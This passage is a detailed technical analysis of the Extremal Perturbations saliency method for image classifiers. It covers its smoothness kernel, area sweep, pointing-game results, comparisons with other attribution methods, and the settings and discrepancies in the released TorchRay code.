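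| Target area | Pixels, as a share of the photograph | Discs | Pixels, as a share of the mask with its margin | Discs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 903 | 0.5 | 1,217 | 0.7 |
| 2.5% | 1,254 | 0.7 | 1,690 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 2,509 | 1.5 | 3,380 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5,018 | 3.0 | 6,760 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 10,035 | 6.0 | 13,520 | 8.0 |

By the code's count, a 2.5% mask is almost exactly one disc, so the search only has to find its position. When the target area is smaller than a disc, either the mask exceeds the target or the search lowers the disc's parameter below 1, which leaves even the centre of the region slightly blurred.

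Fong and colleagues used a target area as small as 1.8% in the pointing game on COCO, because its objects are smaller. If those runs used the default radius on photographs of about this size, the smallest masks were dimmed discs rather than the best 1.8% of the picture. This probably had little effect on the result, since they added up the masks for four areas and blurred the total before finding its highest point.

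The margin also removes the advantage that corners have under a total variation penalty. In the released code, a disc centred on a corner uses over nine tenths of its normal area but keeps only about a quarter of a disc sharp.

### A length in place of a weight

The kernel has a radius in pixels, which is easier to interpret than the weight that total variation needs. A user can compare a radius of 21 pixels with the size of the objects in a photograph before running the search. The radius also doesn't depend on the scale of the score, so doubling every raw score leaves the set of allowed masks unchanged.

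The user still has to choose the radius, and the choice depends on the resolution. On a 448 by 448 version of the photograph, a disc of the same radius would cover about 0.8% of the picture instead of 3.3%. To get the same masks at the higher resolution, the user must double the radius and the grid spacing.

The 2017 method used a smoothness weight, but its coarse grid also set a minimum size of about 24 pixels. Extremal Perturbations drops the weight and roughly doubles this built-in minimum, so more of the masks' smoothness comes from how they are built than a comparison of the formulas suggests.

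Total variation discourages separate regions more than max-convolution does. Splitting one round region into two equal round ones with the same total area makes the outline about 41% longer, and total variation penalizes all of the added length. The max-convolution kernel limits only how fast the mask changes from pixel to pixel, regardless of how many regions there are. The ranked area loss still favours compact masks slightly because mask edges are soft, but less than total variation does.

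This fits what Fong and colleagues saw on the first 60 photographs of ImageNet's validation set, where their masks, unlike the 2017 masks, highlighted several objects of the same class. They attribute the difference to the older method's smoothness penalty. This is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the penalty's effect, because the classifier and the area constraint also changed. The kernel also limits how many separate objects a mask can highlight, since a 10% mask has room for only three or four discs.

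XRAI, another method from 2019, also restricts mask shapes in advance. It builds its regions from superpixels, small patches of similar pixels whose borders follow edges in the photograph, and adds one patch at a time until it has used up the area. In her thesis, Fong suggests that this restriction is meant to prevent adversarial masks, and prefers her own method because it considers a wide range of free-form masks. Her masks are also limited in shape, though, because a union of 46-pixel discs cannot follow a thin pole as a superpixel can.

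Several later methods still use a smoothness weight. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) adds total variation to its loss, as EXP-CAM does. *SSplain* (2025), a method for eye scans, puts a hard limit on how much the mask selects but keeps a weighted smoothness term. Karimzadeh and colleagues draw a smooth outline from a few Fourier terms instead of using a pixel mask.

### How much smoothing is enough

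No published test seems to vary only the kernel's radius. The closest is in *Ablation Path Saliency*, which searches for a sequence of masks of increasing area and smooths each one with a Gaussian filter after every step. The paper varied the filter's width on 100 COCO photographs with ResNet-50. At small widths, many sequences had implausibly high scores, which the paper takes as a sign of adversarial masks. These high-scoring sequences disappeared once the width reached 5 pixels, and the pointing game score was highest at 7 pixels.

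More smoothing sometimes gave worse results. In another version of the method, tested on 100 photographs from the PASCAL VOC collection, the highest point of the map fell on the object 73.8% of the time with a smoothing width of 2 pixels and 52.4% with a width of 7. Always choosing the centre of the image would have scored 71.4%. The wider filter pushed the highest point towards the border, and suppressing the borders afterwards raised the score to 76.4%.

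These widths don't translate into a kernel radius, because the filter averages and the program reapplies it after every step. The paper's conclusion still applies, though. Strong enough smoothing mostly prevents adversarial masks, but nobody can tell in advance how strong it has to be. The paper suggests increasing the smoothing until the implausible scores disappear, which requires no labelled objects. This would also work for a kernel radius, and it would provide the justification for the 21 pixels that Fong and colleagues don't give.

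Smoothing also matters for methods that don't optimise a mask. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based* (2024) examines methods that hide many combinations of image segments and record the classifier's response. As the title indicates, explanation quality depended more on how a method divided and smoothed the image than on which method it was. The study smoothed its masks with a Gaussian filter 10 pixels wide because this made them resemble masks enlarged from a coarse grid.

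In *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) applied the kernel to video and found that smoothing each frame separately gave some frames far too much of the selected area and others almost none. They added a second ranked loss that rewards regions lasting several frames, and tested lengths of 5, 8, 11 and 14 frames on 16-frame clips. The table shows insertion scores on a set of action videos for two networks, one that processes space and time together and one that processes the frames in sequence.

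| Length in frames | Space and time together | Frames in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| No added loss | 0.761 | 0.566 |
| 5 | 0.802 | 0.575 |
| 8 | 0.805 | 0.575 |
| 11 | 0.800 | 0.573 |
| 14 | 0.784 | 0.570 |

For the first network, adding the loss helped much more than choosing the best length, since results for lengths from 5 to 11 frames differed by only 0.005. This is mild evidence that a smoothing length need not be exact, although a radius in space could behave differently from a length in time. Li and colleagues also had to give the added loss its own weight, which they kept small at first and then raised to about the level of the area weight. The kernel still produced smoothness within each frame, but smoothness over time again depended on a weighted penalty.

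## Sweeping the area and choosing the smallest sufficient region

When each mask has a fixed area and smoothness is built in, the obvious number left to choose is the area. Fong and colleagues compute a mask at each of several areas and pick the smallest area whose mask gives a high enough score.

### A separate search for each area

The sweep covers 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the photograph. Each area gets its own search, which starts with the whole photograph sharp and takes 1,600 steps. One photograph therefore needs 9,600 forward and backward passes through the network.

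The mask for each area is optimized separately, so the 20% mask need not contain the 10% mask. In the examples from Fong and colleagues, larger masks mostly add to smaller ones. At 5%, the banjo mask covers the fretboard and the elephant mask covers a tusk. By 20%, the masks show more or less the whole objects.

They also plot the score for a photograph of a porcupine against the area of the region kept sharp. At about 15% of the picture, the score is already higher than for the complete photograph. A second curve gives the score when the same region is blurred and the rest stays sharp. At about 20%, this score is as low as for the fully blurred photograph. So roughly the same fifth of the picture is enough for the score and is also what the score depends on. For Dabkowski and Gal's seals, the region that was enough and the region the score depended on differed greatly in size.

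### How much score is enough

The smallest sufficient area, a*, has this definition:

a* = the smallest a for which Φ(m_a ⊗ x) ≥ Φ₀

Here m_a is the best mask of area a, and Φ₀ is a threshold that the user sets. In the bicycle example, where the score jumps once both wheels are sharp, the threshold determines a*.

| Threshold Φ₀ | a* |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10% |
| 0.40 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 40% |
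| 1.00 | 100% |

A threshold can select the 10% and 20% masks, which no value of λ could. However, the selected area is sensitive to the threshold where the curve is flat. Lowering the threshold from 1.00 to 0.95 shrinks the region from the whole image to 40% of it, while every threshold between 0.41 and 0.90 selects the 30% mask.

Fong and colleagues set Φ₀ to Φ(x), the score of the intact photograph. This looks strict, but it means that a* stays the same under any change of scale that keeps the order of the scores, an advantage they don't mention. This is because a mask that scored higher than the intact photograph before the change still does afterwards.

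Fong and colleagues also allow a fraction of Φ(x) as the threshold, but this is less robust when the score is raw. Suppose the intact photograph scores 20 and the fully blurred one scores 8. Half of the original score is 10, so the blurred photograph falls just below the threshold. Adding 100 to the raw score of every category changes none of the softmax probabilities, but it raises the threshold to 60 and the blurred photograph's score to 108. An empty mask is then sufficient. A fraction makes sense only when measured upwards from the blurred photograph's score, which is how they scale the bar charts in their supplement.

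Masks often reach the full score because blurring also hides evidence against the class. A raw score can rise above its original value, but a softmax score of 0.999 has almost no room to rise. The table gives a* for 58 of the first 60 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, counted from the labels that Fong and colleagues print.

| a* | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
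| Photographs | 3 | 17 | 27 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

A region covering 20% of the image or less was sufficient for 47 of the 58 images. A mousetrap needed 5%, a brain coral 60% and one of two vultures 80%.

### Could a smaller mask do as well?

Fong and colleagues conclude that every mask smaller than the one at a* scores below the threshold, so a single mask describes a whole family of perturbations.

To prove that no mask with area below a* reaches the threshold, suppose one did. The best mask of that smaller area would score at least as high, so it would also reach the threshold, and a* would have been that smaller area. This argument assumes that the sweep includes every area, that each search finds the true best mask, and that "every mask" means every mask in the smooth family M. In practice, none of these assumptions holds.

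The porcupine's score passes the threshold at an area of about 15%, but the sweep tests 10% and then 20%, so a* is 20%. Because the tested areas double at each step up to 40%, a* can be nearly twice the smallest sufficient area.

The claim that a* is the smallest sufficient area is also limited to smooth masks, a restriction the paper's formula omits. Scattered sets of pixels like those of Carter and colleagues can be smaller than a* and may well reach the threshold, but the smooth family is designed to exclude them.

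Checking whether the search finds the best mask is harder. Qi and colleagues' results for the penalised method give a reason for doubt, because I-GOS reached a lower total than the 2017 search at all three settings of the weights. The 2017 search had therefore stopped short of the minimum. Extremal Perturbations uses a different update rule and more steps, but nobody seems to have measured how close it gets to the minimum.

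*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a simpler version of the problem. It divides a picture into 64 patches and looks for the best set of exactly k patches. With k = 6 there are about 75 million sets. A greedy search adds whichever patch helps most at each step, so it can miss patches that only help together, as the bicycle's two wheels do. The paper's method, TRACE, samples complete sets of k patches, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and then samples the patches in those sets more often.

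Gu and colleagues started a greedy search from the set that TRACE found. On one set of ImageNet photographs, this raised the average insertion score from 0.843 to 0.868 for CLIP ViT-L/14, an image model from OpenAI, and from 0.841 to 0.848 for ResNet-101. The greedy search alone had missed better regions, and how much better depended on the classifier. Gu and colleagues state that TRACE returns the best mask it has tried, which may not be the optimum, and that the user must choose k in advance. TRACE has no guarantee of finding the best mask even when it chooses six patches out of 64, and a gradient search over a grid of 1,024 parameters has none either.

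The smallest area in the sweep whose mask reaches the threshold, a*, is only an upper limit on the smallest sufficient area for the chosen blur and smoothness. If the 20% mask reaches the threshold, a region of that size is enough, even if the search was poor. If the 10% mask falls short, a better search might still find a 10% mask that works. The sweep can therefore show that a classifier can recognise a mousetrap from 5% of the image, but not that it needs that much.

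### Scores that rise with area

Fong and colleagues expected larger masks, which leave more of the image visible, to score at least as high as smaller ones. They tested this for all pairs of areas below a*, and it held for 98.45% of ImageNet's validation images. They conclude that the network mostly integrates evidence monotonically, meaning that more of the image gives more support for the class.

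The limit at a* is necessary because the score can fall as the area grows. For the porcupine, a 15% mask scored higher than the whole photograph, so the score must fall somewhere between 15% and 100%.

But the limit also means that many photographs pass the test automatically. When a* is 5%, the sweep has no smaller area to test, and when a* is 10%, the only smaller area is 5%, so there is nothing to compare it with. The next table counts these photographs among the 44 for which Fong and colleagues show masks at successive areas.

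| a* | Tested areas below a* | Comparisons | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 10% | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| 20% | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| 40% or more | 3 to 5 | 3 to 10 | 6 |

Sixteen of the 44 photographs (36%) could not have failed. Another 22 had only one comparison, between the 5% and 10% masks. If these photographs are typical, only 64% could fail, so the overall failure rate of 1.55% corresponds to about 2.4% among those that could. That is still low, so the automatic passes don't overturn the result.

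The larger difficulty is interpreting the result as evidence about the network. Because each mask is found by searching for a high score, a 10% mask can keep what the 5% mask kept and add whichever other part of the picture raises the score most or lowers it least. The score has to fall only if every available addition lowers it. A classifier could therefore pass even if much of the photograph lowered its score for the class, as long as the search could avoid those parts. A failure is also ambiguous, since the search at the larger area may have gone badly.

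The 98.45% figure is better evidence about the method than about how a network integrates evidence. Testing the latter would require adding regions that the search had not picked for their high score, such as random ones. A user who sweeps the area can expect an orderly curve up to a*, and a dip in that range is a reason to rerun the search.

### The pointing game

The pointing game was the main numerical test in Extremal Perturbations. Fong and colleagues ran it on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set (4,952 photographs) and the COCO 2014 validation set, with two networks for each. Their table reports results for all the photographs and for a difficult subset. These are some of the results for all photographs, in percent.

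| Method | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 79.9 | 90.7 | 49.7 | 58.5 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal Perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

RISE hides random parts of the picture thousands of times and averages the masks, weighting each by the score it produced. Contrastive excitation backpropagation, a variant of the excitation method in the 2017 comparison, subtracts the evidence for other classes.

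Extremal Perturbations came first in one of the four columns, VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC, where it beat Grad-CAM by 1.4 points. It came second in one column and third in two, trailing Grad-CAM by 0.8 to 2.7 points in those three. Fong and colleagues' description of their method as competitive is fair.

The result also depends on how the masks are combined and smoothed. A mask of zeros and ones has no single highest point, because thousands of pixels tie at 1. Fong and colleagues therefore computed masks at four areas, added them up, and smoothed the sum with a Gaussian filter whose width was 9% of the photograph's shorter side, or about 20 pixels for a 224-pixel photograph. They used areas of 2.5, 5, 10 and 20% for PASCAL VOC, and 1.8, 2.5, 5 and 10% for COCO.

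If the four masks are nested, their sum is 4 in the smallest region and falls by 1 in each ring outwards, so the highest point usually lies in the smallest region. If the 2.5% mask lands on a different object from the other three, the sum there is only 1, against 3 where the others overlap, so the larger masks decide the result. The areas were chosen using the sizes of the labelled objects in each dataset, which is information about the test and not about the classifier. Fong and colleagues do not report results on COCO with the PASCAL areas.

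The test also doesn't use a*. It adds up the same four areas for every photograph, so the score doesn't show whether the smallest sufficient region is a good choice of mask.

*There and Back Again* (2020) counts a hit when the highest point lies within 15 pixels of the labelled object, and averages the accuracy over the classes. *Playing the network backward* (2026) examined a common version of the pointing game that counts a hit if any of the tied highest pixels lies on the object. This rule gives methods that assign the same value to whole patches hundreds or thousands of chances to score a hit. Drawing one of the tied pixels at random removed most of their advantage. An unsmoothed 10% mask would have had the same advantage, so the Gaussian filter makes the test fairer, though it adds another setting.

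Other objections concern what the game measures. *Ablation Path Saliency* points out, as Fong did with the dumbbells, that a miss may be more informative than a hit. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) argues that the game conflates finding objects with telling one class from another in the same photograph.

*Believe The HiPe* (2021) took its accuracy figures for Extremal Perturbations from Fong and colleagues' 2019 results, so its comparison also depends on their two lists of areas. It measured running time itself and found that Extremal Perturbations took nearly a minute per photograph, RISE over 23 seconds, and its own method under a second with competitive accuracy. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), newer methods that use only the classifier's output score highest on both collections with VGG-16.

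### Against penalty-based masks

The pointing-game table has no row for the 2017 method. Fong and colleagues say only that it was not competitive in this benchmark and that its published results were for GoogLeNet. Their direct comparison is visual, between masks for VGG-16 and masks for GoogLeNet, which were also produced with different software libraries, PyTorch and the older Caffe.

The new and old masks differ in the network, the score, the objective and the way the mask is chosen. Each new mask is shown at a*, an area chosen for that photograph after six searches, while each old mask comes from a single search. Fong and colleagues call the stability that comes from controlling the area "obvious" in these examples, meaning that the masks look sensible from one photograph to the next. The comparison doesn't address what Bansal and colleagues had measured, which was whether the same photograph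 gives the same mask when the search starts differently.

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) ran both methods on the same networks in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*. They used 2,000 ImageNet photographs that the networks classify correctly, leaving out those whose object fills more than half the frame. The table gives averages over ten networks, five standard and five adversarially trained, and the results for the standard GoogLeNet. Localisation is the share of photographs in which a box drawn from the map matches the labelled box.

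| Measure | Extremal Perturbations, ten networks | 2017 method, ten networks | Extremal Perturbations, GoogLeNet | 2017 method, GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 89.7% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 74.2% |
| Localisation | 59.1% | 31.6% | 62.0% | 37.9% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.682 | 0.637 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.075 | 0.079 |

Extremal Perturbations was much better than the 2017 method at finding the object but only slightly better on average insertion score. It scored higher on insertion for all five standard networks and lower for all five adversarially trained ones.

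The tuning favoured Extremal Perturbations. For each network, Nourelahi and colleagues tried eight lists of areas and kept the best. For the 2017 method they tuned only the number of steps and left the weights at the explain.py defaults, 0.01 for area and 0.2 for smoothness. That area weight is in effect about an eightieth of the one Fong and Vedaldi used to find objects, so some of the gap in localisation may come from badly chosen weights in the 2017 method.

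The tuning results give some support to fixed areas. The usual list of 2.5, 5, 10 and 20% was the best of the eight for ten of the twelve networks in the full study, and only the two versions of AlexNet did better with another. Nourelahi and colleagues don't report how much worse the other lists did, but one would hope that a unit that doesn't depend on the score would rarely need a different setting for each network. Extremal Perturbations was slow, taking a median of 32 seconds per photograph for four areas at 800 steps each, against 7.5 seconds for the 2017 method and 0.03 for Grad-CAM, which they recommend. At that speed, the full sweep of six areas at 1,600 steps each would take about a minute and a half.

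A comparison with a newer penalty-based method had the opposite result. Trędowicz and colleagues tested Extremal Perturbations and iGOS++, a successor to I-GOS that still uses weighted penalties, on two vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. In one test, they removed pixels from least to most important and measured how much of the class probability remained. In the other, they kept only the top 10% of pixels and used those to estimate the rest. Higher scores are better on both tests.

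| Test | Network | Extremal Perturbations | iGOS++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the least important first | ViT-B/16 | 55.7 | 59.3 |
| Removing the least important first | DeiT-III-B/16 | 56.5 | 65.3 |
| Keeping the top 10% | ViT-B/16 | 23.7 | 42.8 |
| Keeping the top 10% | DeiT-III-B/16 | 26.2 | 45.1 |

Extremal Perturbations did badly when the test kept 10% of the pixels, which is odd for a method built to find the best 10%. One reason may be the way the test fills in the missing pixels. In a control experiment on a smaller transformer, Trędowicz and colleagues found that a random scatter of 10% of the pixels kept 51.6% of the class probability, while a solid box in the centre kept 13.5%. Evenly scattered pixels let the filling-in step rebuild much of the picture, which puts compact regions at a disadvantage, and the discs of Extremal Perturbations are very compact. This can't explain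 the results of the other test, which replaces removed pixels with a constant colour. There iGOS++ was ahead by 3.6 and 8.8 points. It also took 21.7 seconds per picture, against 40.4 for Extremal Perturbations, with a similar number of passes through the network.

Neither benchmark isolates the effect of fixing the area. By Everett's result, a fixed-area search can't beat a penalised mask of the same size if both use the same blur, smoothness rule and score, and both find their optimum. Any difference between the methods in these tables must come from the sizes of the masks, the smoothness rule, the objective or the quality of the search. To separate these, one could keep the max-convolution and the 2019 search, replace only the ranked area loss with an ordinary area penalty, and compare masks of equal area. No published study seems to have done this.

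### Channels instead of pixels

The sweep also works on masks that select channels inside a network. A channel is one of the grids of numbers that a layer computes, and it tends to respond to a particular kind of pattern anywhere in the picture. Fong and colleagues used a GoogLeNet layer with 528 channels, each a 14 by 14 grid. Each channel is multiplied by its own value in the mask, so a value of 0 removes the channel instead of blurring it.

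The area here is the number of channels kept, and there are no edges to smooth. The sweep covered 21 sizes from 1 to 528, with 300 steps for each. The smallest number of channels that restores the class score to its original value is a*. In the example that Fong and colleagues plot, a* is 25 and the score rises steadily with the number of channels.

Among the 40 photographs with a printed channel count in the supplement by Fong and colleagues, the median is 10 channels, the highest is 100, and 17 photographs need only one. One channel in 528 probably doesn't hold everything a classifier uses to recognise a golden retriever. More likely, removing the other 527 puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, where the raw score of a class can be high for reasons that have little to do with the photograph. The scores of other classes may be just as high, and a threshold on one raw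 score wouldn't detect that.

Fong and colleagues show what the chosen channels respond to by generating an image that strongly activates them and comparing it with an image generated from all the channels. They also average the masks over all the validation photographs of a class and take the channel with the highest average. The two channels they show produce images that look specific to each channel's class.

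Channel masks would also be a good way to test the claim that no smaller mask does as well. There are only 528 masks of one channel and 139,128 masks of two, so a computer could try them all on a photograph and compare the best one with the mask the gradient search found. There are about 336 billion masks of five channels, so the gradient search is again the only practical option.

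## The released TorchRay code and the settings it still needs

Fong and colleagues released their method in TorchRay, a Facebook code library for making saliency maps. In the abstract of their 2019 paper, they write that the area constraint and the smooth masks let them "remove all tunable hyper-parameters from the optimization problem", and they later describe the best mask as "a function of the chosen area a only". However, the TorchRay function that users run takes 17 arguments.

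Three of these settings are the network, the picture and the class. Two control progress reports and two resize the finished mask. The other ten can change the mask itself. Users can change several other numbers only by editing the code. The table lists the most important settings.

| Setting | Default | An argument? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target areas | 10% | yes | Size of each mask; a list gives one mask per area |
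| Perturbation | Gaussian blur | yes | The alternative fades pixels to black |
| Maximum blur | 20 pixels | no | Blur width where the mask is 0 |
| Blur levels | 8 | yes | Number of blurred copies that the program mixes |
| Objective | preservation | yes | Preservation, deletion or both |
| Score | raw class score | yes | The number to maximise |
| Grid step | 7 pixels | yes | Distance between mask parameters |
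| Kernel radius | 21 pixels | yes | Size of the discs that make up a mask |
| Temperature T | 1/20 | no | Sharpness of the smooth maximum |
| Steps | 800 | yes | Length of the search |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | no | Size of each step |
| Area weight | 300, growing 0.35% per step | no | Strength of the ranked area loss |
| Flips | on | yes | Mirrors the picture at every second step |
| Final smoothing | none | yes | Blurs the finished mask |

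Facebook archived the repository on 8 September 2021, so these defaults will not change there and the open bug reports will stay open. One report, from August 2020, concerns the pointing-game evaluation of contrastive excitation backpropagation, the method that came first in both ResNet-50 columns of the 2019 comparison. It is unclear whether the bug affected the published scores.

### What some of the settings do

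To save time, the program blurs the photograph in advance at eight widths, from 20 pixels down to 0, and at each pixel mixes the two copies closest to the required blur. The result differs slightly from the paper's formula. Under the formula, a mask value of 0.93 gives a blur about 1.4 pixels wide, which would leave 8% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 4 pixels. The code averages the sharp photograph with a copy blurred by 2.9 pixels, which leaves half of the contrast. The difference affects only the soft edges of a mask, but classifiers can respond to fine detail there. Karimzadeh and colleagues use a single blur width in their method, partly to avoid artefacts that depend on the mask.

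The code offers the raw class score and a contrastive score, which subtracts the highest score of any other class. In the earlier example, the first mask gives raw scores of 8 for "truck" and 7 for "bus", and the second gives 7 and 2. The first mask therefore has the higher raw score for "truck", but the second has the higher contrastive score, 5 against 1. The code uses the raw score by default, but the usage example in Facebook's documentation imports the contrastive one.

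The objective also varied within the 2019 work. Fong and colleagues used the hybrid objective for their "sanity check" and preservation elsewhere. They give no reason for the switch and no preservation results for the check. The check replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as a result. Their masks for VGG-16 began to look random once the randomisation reached the later convolutional layers. With only the final, fully connected layers randomised, the masks still showed traces of the object, which Fong and colleagues attribute to the intact layers below still encoding it.

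The flips are probably meant to discourage artefacts, as the random shifts of 2017 were. According to the documentation, the program flips the picture at random, but the code flips it at every even-numbered step. The search therefore maximises something close to the average score of the picture and its mirror image. This probably matters little for a dog but could matter more for a shop sign that the classifier recognises by its lettering.

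### Where the paper and the code differ

The paper gives 1,600 steps for each mask, and the code's default is 800. In the paper, the area weight starts at 300 and doubles after one third and two thirds of the steps, ending at 1,200. The code multiplies the weight by 1.0035 after every step, so it doubles about every 198 steps and ends near 4,900.

The final area-loss weight differs fourfold between the paper and the code, but the weight summed over all steps is closer, at about 1.12 million in the paper and 1.32 million in the code. This sum roughly measures how strongly the area loss affects the mask over the whole search.

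If a user sets the code to 1,600 steps to match the paper, the weight on the area loss keeps growing and ends near 80,000, and the summed weight is about 20 times the paper's. Users can set the number of steps through an argument but not the growth rate, so running more steps to search more thoroughly also makes the area loss far stronger.

A strong area loss makes it hard for two pixels, or two whole discs, to swap places. If a disc of 1,690 pixels would do better elsewhere in the photograph, it must either slide there or fade out while another disc fades in. Halfway through the fade, the two discs' 3,380 pixels are all at 0.5, which raises the averaged loss by 0.0125. The resulting penalty is 3.75 units of raw score at a weight of 300, 15 units at 1,200 and about 61 at 4,900. In the code's default search, the weight passes 1,200 halfway through, and from then on a disc can probably only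 slide. The extra 800 steps of a longer search would mostly refine the discs' edges.

The printed kernel formula lacks a minus sign, and its unit of distance is unclear. Fong and colleagues say that the kernel applies "before upsampling", which suggests distances in grid steps. With the sign restored and the code's 7-pixel grid, each disc would then be about 37 pixels across at half height, compared with 46 in the code. The paper gives no grid spacing in pixels, no maximum blur and no learning rate for image masks, so anyone repeating the experiments needs the code for those.

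The paper's text and the code start the mask with every parameter at 1, so the classifier first sees an almost unchanged photograph. A figure caption in the supplement instead describes starting the mask at one half, where the blur is about 10 pixels wide everywhere. Starting at 1 reveals which parts can be blurred with little effect on the score, while starting at one half reveals which parts would raise the score most if sharpened. The two starts could give different results for parts that only help together, like the bicycle's two wheels.

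The released search has no random element because its start and flips are fixed, so running it twice should give the same mask, apart from rounding differences between machines. Fong and colleagues average their pointing-game results over three runs, which suggests that the version they benchmarked did vary. Repeating the seed experiment from *SAM* on the released code would show perfect agreement, but it would not test whether another start leads to a better mask.

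### What "10% of the image" means in the code

As the count of discs showed, the released code measures area on a canvas with a margin, 260 by 260 pixels for a 224 by 224 photograph. That size follows from a few lines of code:

- A step of 7 pixels gives 224 ÷ 7 = 32 parameters per side.
- The program pads the grid by 7 cells at each end and gathers a window of 9 cells around each position, which leaves 32 + 14 − 8 = 38 positions per side.
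- Enlarging by 7 gives 266 pixels, and trimming the last 6 gives 260.

Only a 224 by 224 crop of this mask affects the classifier's input. The crop leaves out 21 pixels at the top and left and 15 at the bottom and right. A 10% target corresponds to 6,760 ones on the full canvas, so a region well inside the photograph can cover 13.5% of the photograph's 50,176 pixels. The table gives the same calculation for the areas in the 2019 sweep.

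| Target area | Ones in the target list | Share of the photograph, if the region lies inside it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,380 | 6.7% |
| 10% | 6,760 | 13.5% |
| 20% | 13,520 | 26.9% |
| 40% | 27,040 | 53.9% |
| 60% | 40,560 | 80.8% |
| 80% | 54,080 | 107.8% |

At 80%, the target list contains more ones than the photograph has pixels, so the constraint hardly restricts the mask at all.

The visible share also depends on where the region lies. If the search produces a round region centred on the left edge, part of its area falls in the margin, where it has no effect on the score. A 10% target then keeps about 9% of the photograph, ignoring soft edges. A region in the middle keeps about 50% more for the same target, so evidence at the border is at a mild disadvantage.

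At the default settings, the canvas is 36 pixels wider and taller than the photograph if the photograph's sides are multiples of 7, and 37 to 42 pixels wider and taller otherwise. A region set to 10% of the canvas can therefore cover 11.7% of a 448 by 448 photograph, and 49% of a 32 by 32 picture like those in CIFAR-10. Pictures this small would need a smaller radius and step anyway, because a single default disc is wider than the picture.

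A user is unlikely to notice this because the code's diagnostic plot prints the mask's area as a share of the full canvas, which is close to the target. Averaging the returned mask gives the true share of the photograph. To keep about 10% of a 224 by 224 photograph with a central region, the target should be about 7.4%.

Fong and colleagues describe the same margin and crop in the paper's appendix, but do not say whether the area loss covers the margin. If their experiments calculated area as the released code does, a photograph with a reported smallest sufficient area of 20% may have kept up to 27%. Comparing masks from the same code is still mostly fair, but comparing a 10% mask from TorchRay with a 10% mask from another method is fair only if someone measures the area each mask keeps.

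### Which settings should matter

The remaining settings do three different jobs, and a user can check them in different ways.

The target area, the type and width of the blur, the score and the objective define the problem the search solves. The flips and the number of blur levels also change it slightly. Search results can't show which of these choices is right. A score of 15 with a 20-pixel blur doesn't make a mask better than one that scores 12 with a 40-pixel blur, because the two searches hid different amounts of evidence.

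The kernel radius, grid step and temperature limit which mask shapes the search can consider. Loosening these limits generally allows a higher score, so the score is a misleading guide for choosing them. A user who picked the radius with the highest score would tend towards tiny discs and the adversarial masks that smoothness is meant to exclude.

The number of steps, the learning rate, the weight schedule and the starting point affect only how the search proceeds, so they would make no difference if it always found the best mask. In practice they might change the result. Masks of equal area are easy to compare, so a user can try several values of these settings with the same area, blur, score function and kernel, check that the masks are the same size, and keep the one with the highest score.

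Few published tests of these settings use Extremal Perturbations itself. The table lists what seem to be all of them, along with the closest tests on other methods.

| Setting | Test on Extremal Perturbations | Closest test on another method |
|---|---|---|
| Target areas | Eight lists of areas, by Nourelahi and colleagues | – |
| Blur width | None | Three widths on the 2017 masks, in *SAM* |
| Score | None | – |
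| Objective | None | Separate and combined objectives, by Phang and colleagues |
| Kernel radius and grid step | None | Smoothing widths, in *Ablation Path Saliency* |
| Number of steps | None | Four step counts on the 2017 masks, in *SAM* |
| Area weight | None | Penalty weights on brain scans |
| Starting mask | None | Random starts in *SAM*; nine positions by Karimzadeh and colleagues |

Karimzadeh and colleagues report that their method, which draws one smooth outline, is robust to blur widths from 10 to 30 pixels, but their test may have barely changed the blur. Their blur window is only 21 pixels wide, which truncates a Gaussian that wide. If they kept that window throughout, the standard deviation of the truncated blur varied only from about 5.6 to 6.0 pixels.

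Their test of the starting position is more informative. Outlines started from nine places in a photograph all ended on the same object, with small differences along the boundary. They add that an outline converges faster and is less likely to get stuck if it starts close to the evidence. The result may not carry over to TorchRay, because their standard outline has 13 adjustable numbers and a TorchRay mask for a 224 by 224 photograph has 1,024.

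Later researchers have mostly used the 2019 method without examining its settings. Karimzadeh and colleagues include it as a baseline under the name "Smooth Mask" and list no settings. It ranked first for sparseness on both of their photograph collections and both networks, with scores between 0.907 and 0.910. They measure sparseness with the Gini index, which for a mask of zeros and ones equals 1 minus the fraction of the picture the mask covers. A mask that covers 9% of the picture scores 0.91 whatever the classifier does, so the method probably ranked first because of its target area, which is set before the search begins.

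*Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) replaces the grid of parameters with a small neural network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its mask value. The method imitates the original smoothing, and it again treats the mask as a function of the area and looks for the smallest area that suffices. Making the area an input of the network simplifies the sweep over areas, but users still have to choose values for the blur, the score and the smoothing.

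The July 2026 survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* claims a narrower benefit for the fixed area than the 2019 abstract does, namely that the hard constraint "avoids sensitivity to the Lagrange multiplier λ", the penalty weight. This is correct for the mathematical problem, which contains no λ when the area constraint is exact. It is plausible but untested for the released code, where λ grows sixteenfold during the search. The calculation for a moving disc suggests that this schedule can determine which layout survives. Still, the weight no longer sets the size of the mask, which was its most arbitrary effect in 2017.

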